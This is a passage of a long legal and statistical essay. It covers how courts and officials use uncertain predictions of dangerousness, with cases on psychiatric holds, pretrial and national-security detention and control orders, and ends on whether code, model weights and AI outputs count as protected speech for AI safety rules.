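In clinical prediction, a doctor or psychologist gathers whatever seems relevant about a patient and weighs it by experience. An actuarial instrument fixes the questions and their weights in advance, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same score. Some widely used tools fall in between, giving the clinician a fixed list of factors but leaving the final judgement to the clinician.

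Clinicians have trouble weighing many facts at once. Monahan described an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades, first from four facts and then from the same four plus 18 more. Their predictions were better with four facts, but they were more confident with 22. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) reports that actuarial methods outperformed clinical ones in studies published between 1970 and 2000, although accuracy improved only a little over those decades.

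The strongest predictor in scored instruments is past violence, so these instruments rarely identify a person who is about to be violent for the first time. Monahan thought that clinicians might do better with rare events that an instrument's designers had not foreseen.

The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study was designed to correct weaknesses in the early research. Its researchers followed 1,136 patients discharged from hospitals at several sites and measured 134 variables chosen for their links to violence. They interviewed the patients repeatedly and gathered information from other sources rather than relying on arrest records alone. They built a branching series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. When researchers tried the method on new patients, it scored 0.63 or 0.70, depending on how they defined violence, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is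 perfect.

That scale, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discrimination, which is how well an instrument ranks people. An AUC of 0.70 means that, 70 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who became violent will have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not.

An instrument is well calibrated if, among the people it gives a 20 per cent risk, about 20 per cent become violent. If an instrument reports double everyone's true risk, it still ranks people in the same order, so its AUC does not change. But an official who restricts everyone scoring above 15 per cent will then restrict people whose true risk is only 10 per cent. A court that uses Kaplan's formula therefore needs a well-calibrated instrument, and a high AUC does not show that it has one.

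The choice of cut-off also affects how many people are missed or wrongly flagged. *Risk assessment and receiver operating characteristic curves* breaks down results for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a common actuarial tool that sorts people into nine categories. Of 362 people, 26 became violent. Flagging everyone in category 7 or above would have caught 12 of the 26 and wrongly flagged 48 others. Lowering the cut-off to category 5 would have caught 23 of the 26 but wrongly flagged 194 others.

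### What the meta-analyses found

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the largest summary of such results. It combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering 24,827 people. Nearly a quarter of them offended over an average of about four years. Of the people the tools rated at moderate or high risk of violent offending, a median of 41 per cent went on to offend violently. The figure was 23 per cent for sexual offending and 52 per cent for any offence, according to the National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending*.

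The tools did better at identifying people who were safe. For violence, a median of 91 per cent of those judged low-risk did not offend. High figures like this are easy to reach because most people in most samples would not have offended anyway. In the 5 per cent example above, calling everyone harmless without using the test would be right 95 per cent of the time. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using the tools as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

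Ten years of further research has changed little. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. For the four tools with enough good validations to combine, the average AUC for violent reoffending ran from 0.64 to 0.72, about the same as for the instruments of the 1990s. The review rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias. Only one study reported calibration, so a court can learn almost nothing from this research about whether 20 per cent of people given a 20 per cent risk go on to reoffend. *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability*, a 2026 meta-analysis of men with a history of sexual offending, also measured discrimination, and had to pool its studies because most contained fewer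 than 20 men who reoffended.

Better tools would help less than one might hope, because the harms that most justify confinement are rare. Buchanan took the reciprocal of the predictive value to get the "number needed to detain", which is how many flagged people a hospital must hold to prevent one violent act. At the accuracy the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide achieved in one validation, that number is five or six if 10 per cent of patients would be violent. In a large American study of patients with schizophrenia, 3.6 per cent committed an assault with a weapon or caused serious injury within six months. At that rate the number is 15, and raising the tool's sensitivity by a fifth would only reduce it to 13.

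There may also be a limit to how accurately violence can be predicted, because it may depend partly on chance, such as who happens to be in the bar that night. If so, a different set of patients would offend if the same year happened again, and no instrument could identify them in advance. Buchanan points out that researchers usually assume that certain patients are going to be violent and that the difficulty lies in finding them.

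### *Barefoot v. Estelle*

The Supreme Court had to decide how to treat evidence of this quality in a death penalty case. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murder. To sentence him to death, jurors also had to find beyond reasonable doubt that there was "a probability" that he would commit further violent crimes and remain a threat to society. The statute set no minimum for that probability.

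The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) describe how two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, testified for the state without having examined Barefoot. He had four earlier convictions for drugs and illegal possession of firearms, none involving violence. The prosecutor described a man with Barefoot's history and asked the psychiatrists what they would expect of him. The jury, which deliberated for an hour, heard Holbrook predict violence "within reasonable psychiatric certainty" and Grigson put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

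The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two out of three long-term predictions of violence by psychiatrists were wrong, and that psychiatrists had no special expertise in making them. The majority did not dispute the figure but still held that the Constitution allowed the testimony. Justice Byron White wrote that excluding it would be like trying to "disinvent the wheel". The Court had already allowed Texas to base death sentences on future danger and had let jurors judge that danger without experts, so White saw little sense in excluding only psychiatrists. He also argued that a ban would threaten other decisions based on predictions, including bail, parole and psychiatric commitment.

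White also argued that trials can deal with weak evidence because the defence can cross-examine the state's psychiatrists and call its own, and jurors can then give the prediction whatever weight it deserves. He noted that the association did not say psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time".

Barefoot's own trial is poor support for that argument. When his lawyer asked about the studies, Holbrook said he disagreed with them, and Grigson said that only a small minority of psychiatrists accepted their conclusions and that the American Psychiatric Association did not. The association's brief to the Supreme Court contradicted Grigson, but the jurors never saw it. The defence called no expert at trial, and Texas law offered poor defendants a total of $500 for investigation and expert witnesses.

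Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, thought cross-examination could not undo the influence of a doctor's prestige on jurors. He argued that a layman with the relevant statistics could predict violence at least as well as a psychiatrist, so the testimony added no knowledge. He would have accepted such evidence in a lawsuit over money but not where a life was at stake. This is close to Kaplan's reasoning, since a wrongful execution makes C very large and raises the threshold far above one in three.

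Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling against him the "most roundly-criticized" criminal procedure decision in modern history. The Court decided only that the Constitution does not bar jurors from hearing such predictions, so legislators can still exclude them or require better ones. It did not decide that an unreliable forecast is enough on its own to meet a standard of proof.

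### Group statistics and the individual

Some psychologists object that a court can learn nothing about an individual from a figure for a group. If 20 out of 100 people with a man's score became violent, he belongs either with the 20 or with the 80, and the score cannot show which. Fazel and colleagues partly agreed, saying that the tools could sort groups roughly but "not safely determine criminal prognosis in an individual case" (quoted in the National Elf Service's *Review finds insufficient evidence base*). In 2007, the psychologist Stephen Hart and two colleagues calculated margins of error for individual predictions and found them so wide that the predictions were "virtually meaningless". Earley endorses this verdict in *Can psychiatrists and other mental health practitioners predict violence?*

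Those margins are wide because the calculation treats each person as a sample of one, which makes any yes-or-no event look hopelessly uncertain. A revolver with one cartridge in six chambers will either fire or not on the next pull, but the one-in-six risk is still a good reason not to pull the trigger. Patients accept operations based on other patients' survival rates, and Buchanan notes that researchers judge tools for predicting violence by the same statistical methods as medical screening tests.

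The objection would also rule out clinical judgement. A psychiatrist who fears a man because he has stopped his medication and threatened his brother is relying on what other men did in similar circumstances, but has not counted the cases.

Two narrower objections remain. The first is that a group's rate of violence may be poorly known. Only four of the 362 people described above were in the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide's top category, and one of them became violent. That is 25 per cent, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. The second is that the rate may not carry over from one place to another. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, by Singh, Fazel and colleagues, collected data on 13,045 people assessed with nine widely used tools and found that the rate of violence in the high-risk group varied from study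 to study.

The other objection to risk scores is moral, and it applies even when the scores are accurate. People who use a score hold a person to account for what others did, and sometimes for traits he cannot change. Monahan listed race among the statistical predictors of violent crime, but thought a clinician could refuse on principle to make a prediction that used it.

### The errors that confinement hides

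When a hospital releases a patient who then kills someone, everyone learns of the mistake, but no event reveals that it has detained a patient who would have harmed nobody. The patient can't prove this while he is detained, because his good behaviour on the ward could equally mean that he was never dangerous or that detention is preventing harm. Similarly, if a suspended AI model caused no disaster, that wouldn't show whether the suspension was necessary.

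Blackmun cited research suggesting that psychiatrists may predict too much violence because they fear blame for releasing the wrong person. Judges correct psychiatrists less often than the law assumes. Steadman's team found that New York courts agreed with psychiatrists' recommendations about 90 per cent of the time in cases about whether defendants were fit for trial.

Confinement distorts the evidence because most follow-up studies can include only people whom somebody decided to release, and they are likely to be less dangerous than those still confined. An instrument that predicts violence well among released people may therefore do worse among those a court is considering confining. Monahan wrote that, for patients whom police bring in after a recent violent act, the base rate of violence would "remain unknown" unless someone was willing to release some of them and watch what happened.

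Few officials would release people at random to test predictions of danger, and anyone harmed as a result would have a strong complaint. New York learned how accurate its predictions about the Baxstrom patients were only because a court ruled, for reasons unrelated to accuracy, that the state had used the wrong procedure. A law that sets fixed time limits on detention routinely produces the same kind of evidence, because each release tests the prediction that led to the confinement.

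## Emergency detention and proof that comes afterwards

Many legal systems let officials detain someone on weak evidence for a short time, then require them to prove more or let the person go. Under Kaplan's formula, a short restriction needs less proof than a long one, which supports this design. The evidence should also improve over time, as doctors examine patients and detectives question witnesses. The design works only if the second stage takes place and release undoes most of the harm.

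### A psychiatric hold in California

Suppose a woman calls the police because her brother, who has schizophrenia, has stopped eating and says that the neighbours are poisoning him. California's *Welfare and Institutions Code Section 5150* lets a police officer or an authorised mental health professional take him into custody on probable cause that a mental disorder makes him gravely disabled or a danger to himself or others. A psychiatric facility may then hold him for up to 72 hours to assess and treat him, without a judge approving the detention beforehand.

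If the staff think he needs longer, they may certify him for up to 14 more days of treatment, according to *BHIN 23-051* from the state health department (DHCS). He is then entitled to a review hearing within four days of the certification, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 5256*, so a week can pass before his first hearing. The hearing can be held without a judge, and Casemine's *Cal. Welf. and Inst. Code § 5256.1* lists doctors, lawyers, registered nurses, social workers and certified law students among those who may conduct it. A patient who wants a judge can instead ask for a habeas corpus hearing, in which a court decides whether the detention is lawful.

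The hearing officer applies the same standard as the police officer did. Public.Law's *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5256.6* allows the detention to continue if there is probable cause to believe that the patient is dangerous or gravely disabled. In counties that have adopted the option, staff can then certify a gravely disabled patient for up to 30 more days. San Mateo County Health's *5270 Certification Review Hearings* (2025) provides for another hearing at that point, also on probable cause. The state can therefore hold him for 47 days on probable cause, and only a conservatorship after that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Until then, the hearings improve only the procedure, by letting him hear the case against him and answer it with an advocate's help.

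A time limit can also leave some patients unprotected. Some people used to wait for days in emergency departments because no psychiatric bed was free, and because nobody certified them, they had no right to a review hearing. Since January 2023, anyone held for more than 72 hours without certification, at any facility, must also have a hearing, according to San Bernardino County's *Guidance for Detaining Persons by 5150 Application in Non-LPS Designated Facility* (2025).

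Nobody publishes a national figure for how many holds turn into longer commitments. Gi Lee and David Cohen, in *Incidences of Involuntary Psychiatric Detentions in 25 U.S. States* (2020), found usable counts of emergency detentions in only half the states, and counted about 591,000 in 24 states in 2014. California's auditor found that nearly 7,400 people in Los Angeles County had gone through five or more short holds in three years, without the proof that a long commitment requires.

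The best evidence on whether short holds help comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a hold can last 120 hours. *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), by Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy, compares similar patients who were treated differently because some doctors approve far more holds than others and patients see whichever doctor is on duty. Among patients about whom doctors would disagree, being hospitalised nearly doubled both the chance of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months and the chance of being charged with a violent crime. The result comes from one county and does not apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit. In the borderline cases, though, even a few days' detention seems to have increased the harm it was meant to prevent.

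### From arrest to pretrial detention

American police may arrest someone without a warrant if they have probable cause. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the Supreme Court required a judge or magistrate to check promptly that probable cause existed. The check can be informal, and the suspect need not be present. Riverside County in California did it at the suspect's first court appearance, which it held within two days, excluding weekends and holidays. Someone arrested late in the week could therefore wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving.

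In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that a judicial ruling on probable cause within 48 hours of a warrantless arrest is normally prompt enough. After 48 hours, the burden of proof moves to the government, which must show an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance, and an intervening weekend does not count as one. Even a shorter delay is unlawful if the police use it to look for evidence to justify the arrest. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, argued for a 24-hour limit. The magistrate applies the same standard of proof that the officer had to meet to make the arrest, but has not already decided that it was met.

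Under the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984, prosecutors who want to keep a defendant in jail until trial because he is dangerous must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. The hearing takes place at the first court appearance or within a few days of it. The defendant has a lawyer, can testify and cross-examine witnesses, and can appeal at once.

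The Supreme Court upheld the act by six votes to three in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno and Vincent Cafaro as leaders of the Genovese crime family and described wiretaps and witnesses linking Salerno to two murder plots. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the detention was regulation rather than punishment, citing the act's restriction to people arrested for certain serious crimes and the limits that the law on speedy trials placed on how long detention could last. He called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception".

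Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that if a jury acquitted a defendant, the government could not go on holding him, however strong its evidence that he was dangerous. Marshall argued that the charge alone must therefore make the difference, although the law presumes that a person who has only been charged is innocent. He also pointed out that prosecutors had told a court that no conditions would make Cafaro's release safe, then let him out after he secretly agreed to help them.

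Pretrial detention was meant to be an exception, but Alison Siegler, who runs a legal clinic at the University of Chicago, reports in *Freedom Denied* (2022) that federal courts jailed about three quarters of defendants before trial by 2019, up from fewer than a quarter in the mid-1980s. The later figure includes many immigration cases. For some drug and gun charges, the Bail Reform Act also presumes danger once there is probable cause for the crime, so defendants have to produce evidence that they are safe. This presumption weakens the protection of a high standard of proof, because the law supplies part of the proof.

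### Gun removal orders

More than twenty states let a judge order the temporary removal of a person's guns because he may soon shoot himself or somebody else. Under Colorado's 2019 law, for example, a police officer or relative files a petition, and the judge can decide it without telling the owner, since a warning would give him time to hide the guns or use them. The petitioner must first prove a significant risk in the near future by a preponderance of the evidence. The court must then hold a full hearing within 14 days, where the owner has a lawyer and the petitioner must prove the risk by clear and convincing evidence. An order made at that hearing lasts up to 364 days. The owner can ask once for it to end early, but he must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he is safe.

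Researchers found court records for 109 petitions filed in the law's first year. Judges granted 61 temporary orders and 49 year-long ones. Most temporary orders therefore seem to have met the higher standard, although some owners may not have contested them.

In a 2017 study of a similar law in Connecticut, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues examined 762 gun removals and found that 21 of the owners later killed themselves, six of them with a gun. Because suicide attempts with guns are much more often fatal than attempts by other means, they could estimate how many more owners would have died if the police had left the guns. They concluded that one suicide was prevented for every 10 to 20 removals, though this figure depends on their assumptions about what the owners would otherwise have done. If it is right, 9 to 19 other owners lost their guns for each suicide prevented. Many people would accept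 that ratio for a restriction that lasts months and leaves the owner free, but would reject it for imprisonment.

A later hearing can't repair every mistake. In November 2018, police in Maryland came to Gary Willis's house shortly after 5 a.m. to serve a gun removal order he didn't know about. He answered the door with a gun, and officers shot and killed him in the struggle that followed. A judge who signs such an order has to consider the danger of surprising the gun owner as well as the danger he poses.

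### Korematsu and the missing hearing

Governments that detain people in the name of national security often delay proving that the detention was justified, or never do so. In 1942 the US Army forced nearly 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry, about two thirds of them American citizens, to leave the West Coast, and held most of them in camps. A court convicted Fred Korematsu, a welder born in Oakland, for staying.

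The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Hugo Black accepted the army's claim that it had no quick way to separate the disloyal from the loyal. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, asked how the Court could know that the orders were necessary when "no evidence whatever on that subject has been taken". Justice Frank Murphy observed that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents individually within months of the outbreak of war, and had interned only about 2,000. Britain interned thousands more without new hearings when France fell in 1940, which weakens his example, but the tribunals do show that individual hearings were possible.

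The government's lawyers knew that some of the army's evidence was wrong. General John DeWitt, who ordered the removal, had reported illegal radio transmissions and signals from the shore to enemy ships. The Federal Communications Commission and the FBI had investigated and found nothing to support this. Two Justice Department lawyers drafted a footnote to warn the Court, but their superiors weakened it until it no longer gave that warning. DeWitt's original report had also said that lack of time was not the problem, because he thought the army could not tell loyal from disloyal Japanese Americans however long it took. War Department officials had him change that passage to match the argument in court, and burned the earlier copies.

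Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher whom the army had held in the camps, found a surviving copy in the early 1980s, and the historian Peter Irons found the lawyers' memos. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, cancelled Korematsu's conviction in 1983, nearly four decades after the emergency ended. Judges who defer to officials on the facts depend on the officials' honesty. Even an honest mistake would have gone uncorrected here, because the army did not have to hold a hearing on anyone's loyalty before removing them.

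### Hamdi and the shifted burden

In 2001, local forces in Afghanistan captured Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen, and handed him to the US military. The government held him without charge for more than two years as an "enemy combatant". Its evidence was a nine-paragraph statement by a Defense Department official, Michael Mobbs, who had read the files but had not witnessed anything he described.

Eight of the nine justices in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) rejected the government's position that this was enough. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of them, applied the *Mathews* balance described earlier. She held that the military needs no hearing to capture someone in battle, but that if it decides to keep holding a citizen, it must tell them the factual basis and give them a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker.

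She then made the hearing easier for the government, which could rely on hearsay and could have its evidence presumed correct. Once officials had offered credible evidence that the detainee was an enemy combatant, he would have to produce more persuasive evidence that he was not. A man held in a naval prison in South Carolina would find it hard to collect evidence from an Afghan battlefield. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought the government had to charge a citizen with a crime or release him, unless Congress suspended habeas corpus.

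Hamdi never got his hearing. The government sent him to Saudi Arabia in October 2004 on condition that he give up his citizenship. Foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay later won the right to challenge their detention in court, where the government had to meet only the preponderance standard. In July 2010 an appeals court criticised trial judges for examining each piece of evidence separately instead of weighing it all together. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues, in *No Hearing Habeas* (2012), found that detainees won 59 per cent of the 34 cases decided before that month and 8 per cent of the 12 decided afterwards, although the nominal standard of proof had not changed. Twelve cases are few, and detainees with stronger claims may have gone first, but such a steep fall suggests that how judges treat the government's evidence can matter more than the formal standard.

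### The Belmarsh judgment

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament allowed the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for internal security, to indefinitely detain foreign nationals he could not deport, often because they might face torture at home. He had to reasonably believe that their presence endangered national security and suspect that they were terrorists. Several were held in Belmarsh prison in London. To pass the law, the government suspended part of the right to liberty under the European Convention on Human Rights, which a state may do in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation".

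In December 2004, nine judges of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled on a challenge to the law by nine men in *A and Others v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Eight accepted the government's view that an emergency existed, or declined to overrule it. Lord Bingham explained that this was largely a political judgement, so the views of ministers and Parliament deserved great weight. Lord Hoffmann dissented on this point. He accepted that terrorists could kill many people but did not think they threatened the life of the nation, and wrote that laws like this one were the real threat.

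Eight of the nine judges then ruled against the measure. The government accepted that some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, yet it had not found it necessary to lock them up. If milder measures were enough for them, they should have been enough for the foreign suspects. The government also let the foreign suspects leave for any country that would take them, and one of them had gone to France. That made little sense if the men were as dangerous as the government said, because they could plot from there. The judges reached this conclusion without seeing the secret intelligence or disputing the forecast of attacks. Judge Morrow had tested the Chinatown quarantine in the same way, against the officials' own account of the danger.

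### Control orders and the moving standard

In 2005 Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which applied to both British and foreign suspects. An order could impose a long daily curfew, an electronic tag, limits on visitors and a ban on using the internet. Since then Parliament has changed the required proof of involvement in terrorism three times.

| Period | Measure | What the Home Secretary needed | Time limit |
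|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2011 | Control orders | Reasonable grounds for suspecting involvement | 12 months, renewable without limit |
| 2011–2015 | Terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) | Reasonable belief in involvement | Two years |
| 2015–2021 | TPIMs | Involvement more likely than not (the balance of probabilities) | Two years |
| Since 2021 | TPIMs | Reasonable belief in involvement | Five years |

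A court normally has to approve an order before it takes effect, and reviews it more fully afterwards. Under the 2005 act, ministers could also ask a court for a stronger order amounting to detention, which required proof on the balance of probabilities, but they never did.

The 2015 increase followed a recommendation by David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws. Ministers reversed it after two attacks in London, at Fishmongers' Hall in November 2019 and in Streatham in February 2020. The first version of their bill would have restored the suspicion standard and removed the time limit, but the House of Lords, which by then was no longer also a court, resisted. A senior counter-terrorism officer told members of Parliament that the higher standard had never stopped the authorities from imposing a TPIM. Both attackers had terrorism convictions, which would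 have proved involvement under any standard in the table.

All these standards concern what the suspect has already done. The Home Secretary, subject to court review, has always made the forecast that restricting him is necessary to protect the public. The changes in wording therefore affected the part of the case that was easier to prove. Ministers made few orders under any of the standards. They imposed control orders on 52 men in six years, and seven absconded.

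### Secret evidence and the gist

Much of the evidence in these cases came from informants and intercepted messages, which the government would not reveal. British courts considered it in closed hearings that excluded the suspect and his own lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represented the suspect's interests there. After seeing the secret material, the advocate could test whether an informant was consistent, but needed permission to discuss the case with the suspect, even to ask where he had been on the day in question.

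The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), brought by eleven of the men detained under the 2001 law. The judges allowed secret evidence, provided that the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. For example, a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates could offer an alibi or an innocent explanation without learning who had accused him. The procedure was unfair if the open case contained only general assertions and the national court relied mainly on the secret part. The government had told two of the men that they were accused of moving large sums of money, but not what connected the money to terrorism, so they could not rebut that connection. The court found a breach for four of the eleven.

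Later that year the House of Lords applied the ruling to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. A person under such an order must be told the "gist" of the case against him, enough to give effective instructions, even if disclosure would harm national security. Lord Hoffmann thought that the European judges were wrong and that the ruling might destroy the system of control orders, but he felt bound by it. His objection has some force, because a court may be quite sure that a man is dangerous on evidence it cannot reveal. The counter-argument is that a judge who has heard only one side cannot know how sure to be. The government lifted the order on AF rather than tell him more.

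The right to know the gist of secret evidence does not apply in every case. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance had no such right in his discrimination claim, partly because his liberty was not at stake. A business that loses a licence on secret evidence may therefore be told less about the case against it than a suspect confined to his home.

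### Who decides that an emergency exists

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the US president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". Before 2025, presidents had used it only during the War of 1812 and the two world wars. On 14 March 2025 President Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was invading the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government. The proclamation made any Venezuelan aged 14 or over whom officials identified as a member liable to immediate removal, except naturalised citizens and lawful permanent residents.

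The next day the government flew more than a hundred men to a prison in El Salvador without hearings, although a judge had ordered it not to. In April the Supreme Court ruled that detainees could challenge their removal only through habeas corpus, in the district where they were held, but that they had to receive notice in time to do so. Later that month officials in Texas gave detainees about 24 hours' notice and no information on how to contest their removal. In *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court held that this notice "surely does not pass muster". It noted the government's claim that it could not bring back a man it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. Holding the hearing afterwards makes sense for a three-day hold, but it does not help someone whom no court can bring back.

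The case of the men on the first flights shows the difficulty. In December 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the government to bring them back for hearings, according to Law360's *J.G.G. et al v. TRUMP et al*. The government appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans* reports that two appeals judges disagreed about the order when they heard the case in September 2026.

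The Supreme Court has not decided whether there was an invasion, or who decides. A Fifth Circuit panel came closest to settling this, by two votes to one. Southwick (2025), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, wrote that judges must accept the president's findings about what has happened, including who directs the gang, but decide for themselves what "invasion" means and whether the facts he describes amount to one. The president must therefore describe some facts, because a court could not apply the law to a proclamation that simply announced an invasion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Suffers New Setback on Use of Wartime Deportation Law* explains that the panel took the president's account as true and still found no armed, organised force, and so no invasion. Whether a given man belongs to the gang is a separate question, which the Supreme Court has left to judges.

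Southwick drew on *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), in which the Supreme Court treated a governor's decision to call out troops as conclusive but struck down what he did with them. The Belmarsh judges divided their task in much the same way. The weakness of this approach is that even a false finding of fact binds the court. Steve Vladeck, a law professor and critic of the proclamation, notes that the government's own intelligence agencies rejected its factual basis. Under the panel's rule that would not have mattered, just as it would not have mattered in 1944 that the signals to enemy ships that General DeWitt reported did not exist.

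The panel's ruling no longer has any force, because the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case. Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, then dismissed the appeal on 13 August 2026 without deciding the question. The government had already deported all three men under ordinary immigration law, so an order protecting them from the 1798 act could not help them. Judge James Ho agreed with the dismissal but would also have ruled for the president. He argued that judges do not question a declaration of war by Congress and should likewise accept a president's proclamation of invasion as sufficient proof of the emergency. He quoted an 1827 Supreme Court opinion, *Martin v. Mott*, which said that the evidence of an imminent invasion might have to stay secret.

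The three men had asked for a ruling on the president's claim, but the government chose a milder legal route, ordinary deportation, which ended the case before they got one. No binding ruling therefore prevents this president or a later one from using the same theory again. Vladeck writes that, on the public evidence, the government has removed nobody under the act since 15 March 2025. He also argues that deporting the three men by ordinary means suggests the extraordinary power may never have been necessary.

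A related case may settle who determines that an invasion exists. Macagnone (2026), in *Trump's 'invasion' asylum ban to face justices*, reports that the Supreme Court agreed on 13 November to review another proclamation, which relies on an "invasion" at the southern border to deny asylum there. A ruling is likely by the end of June 2027, but the justices could decide the case on the wording of the asylum laws and leave that question open. The proclamation, in force since January 2025, remains in effect while they consider it.

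## Which rights AI safety rules touch and how strictly courts review them

In detention cases, courts designed most of their rules on proof around the loss of physical liberty. AI safety rules usually restrict other freedoms, such as publishing a model, owning computers or keeping records private. How much evidence American judges require depends heavily on which right a rule restricts.

If a state bans training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power, a company that sues over its property will probably get only rational-basis review. Under that test, the Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If the company instead persuades the judge that the state is restricting speech because of its content, strict scrutiny applies, and speculation is not enough. Evidence that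 would be enough to uphold the ban in the property case could therefore be too weak in the speech case, which gives AI companies a strong reason to describe their products as speech.

### Code as expression

In the 1990s, American export regulations required a licence to publish encryption software online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish the source code of his own encryption program. People write and read source code, which is translated into machine language, called object code, for a computer to run.

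In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled that encryption source code is expression, because cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The dissenting judge saw the code as a tool for building an encryption machine. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit protected all source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court added that judges should consider what code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

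In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a narrower view. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for 3D-printing guns. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. The judges agreed that some code is speech, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use for expression. The company had not alleged enough facts to show that its files were expressive, so it lost before New Jersey had to produce any evidence that the files were dangerous.

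Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Court told New Jersey to respond. A ruling could also affect AI export controls, which officials used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

### Weights and outputs

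In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine which American restrictions on dangerous AI would survive a lawsuit. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, and they favour such restrictions. They expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them in readable programming languages and discuss them with one another. They don't expect courts to protect model weights, arguing that these are trillions of numbers that nobody debates one by one and that instruct a machine rather than a person.

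Mark and Scher support this by comparing weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. But the judges expressed "no opinion" on object code, because they had no evidence about its expressive uses. The Third Circuit's ruling supports Mark and Scher better, though researchers could also use it to reply. Some scientists publish weights so that others can study how a model works or repeat an experiment, which resembles the peer review that persuaded the *Bernstein* majority. A court might therefore protect only some releases of weights.

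Mark and Scher think courts will treat text that someone produces with a model as that person's own speech, even if the person could not predict the exact words. Readers have rights too, and the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib argues instead that a model's answer is not any human's speech, because the developer did not know what the model would write and the user only asked a question.

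Under Salib's view, officials could restrict dangerous answers without facing strict scrutiny. A state could also forbid chatbots to criticise the governor, unless readers' right to receive information prevented that. Mark and Scher's view protects against such censorship but makes safety rules harder to defend. A law requiring models to withhold instructions for making a biological weapon restricts text because of its subject, so strict scrutiny could apply. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define the forbidden information precisely and to borrow from the companies' own safety policies, which would help show that the law goes no further than necessary.

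### Bans before publication

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone hears it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court lifted an order closing a Minneapolis newspaper that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

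Forty years later, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War and lost 6–3. Justice Potter Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." Under his test, a serious harm that is only probable does not justify a ban.

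The government won such a case in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and worked from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Its officials swore that the article would help other countries build the bomb, while scientists supporting the magazine said the main ideas were already public.

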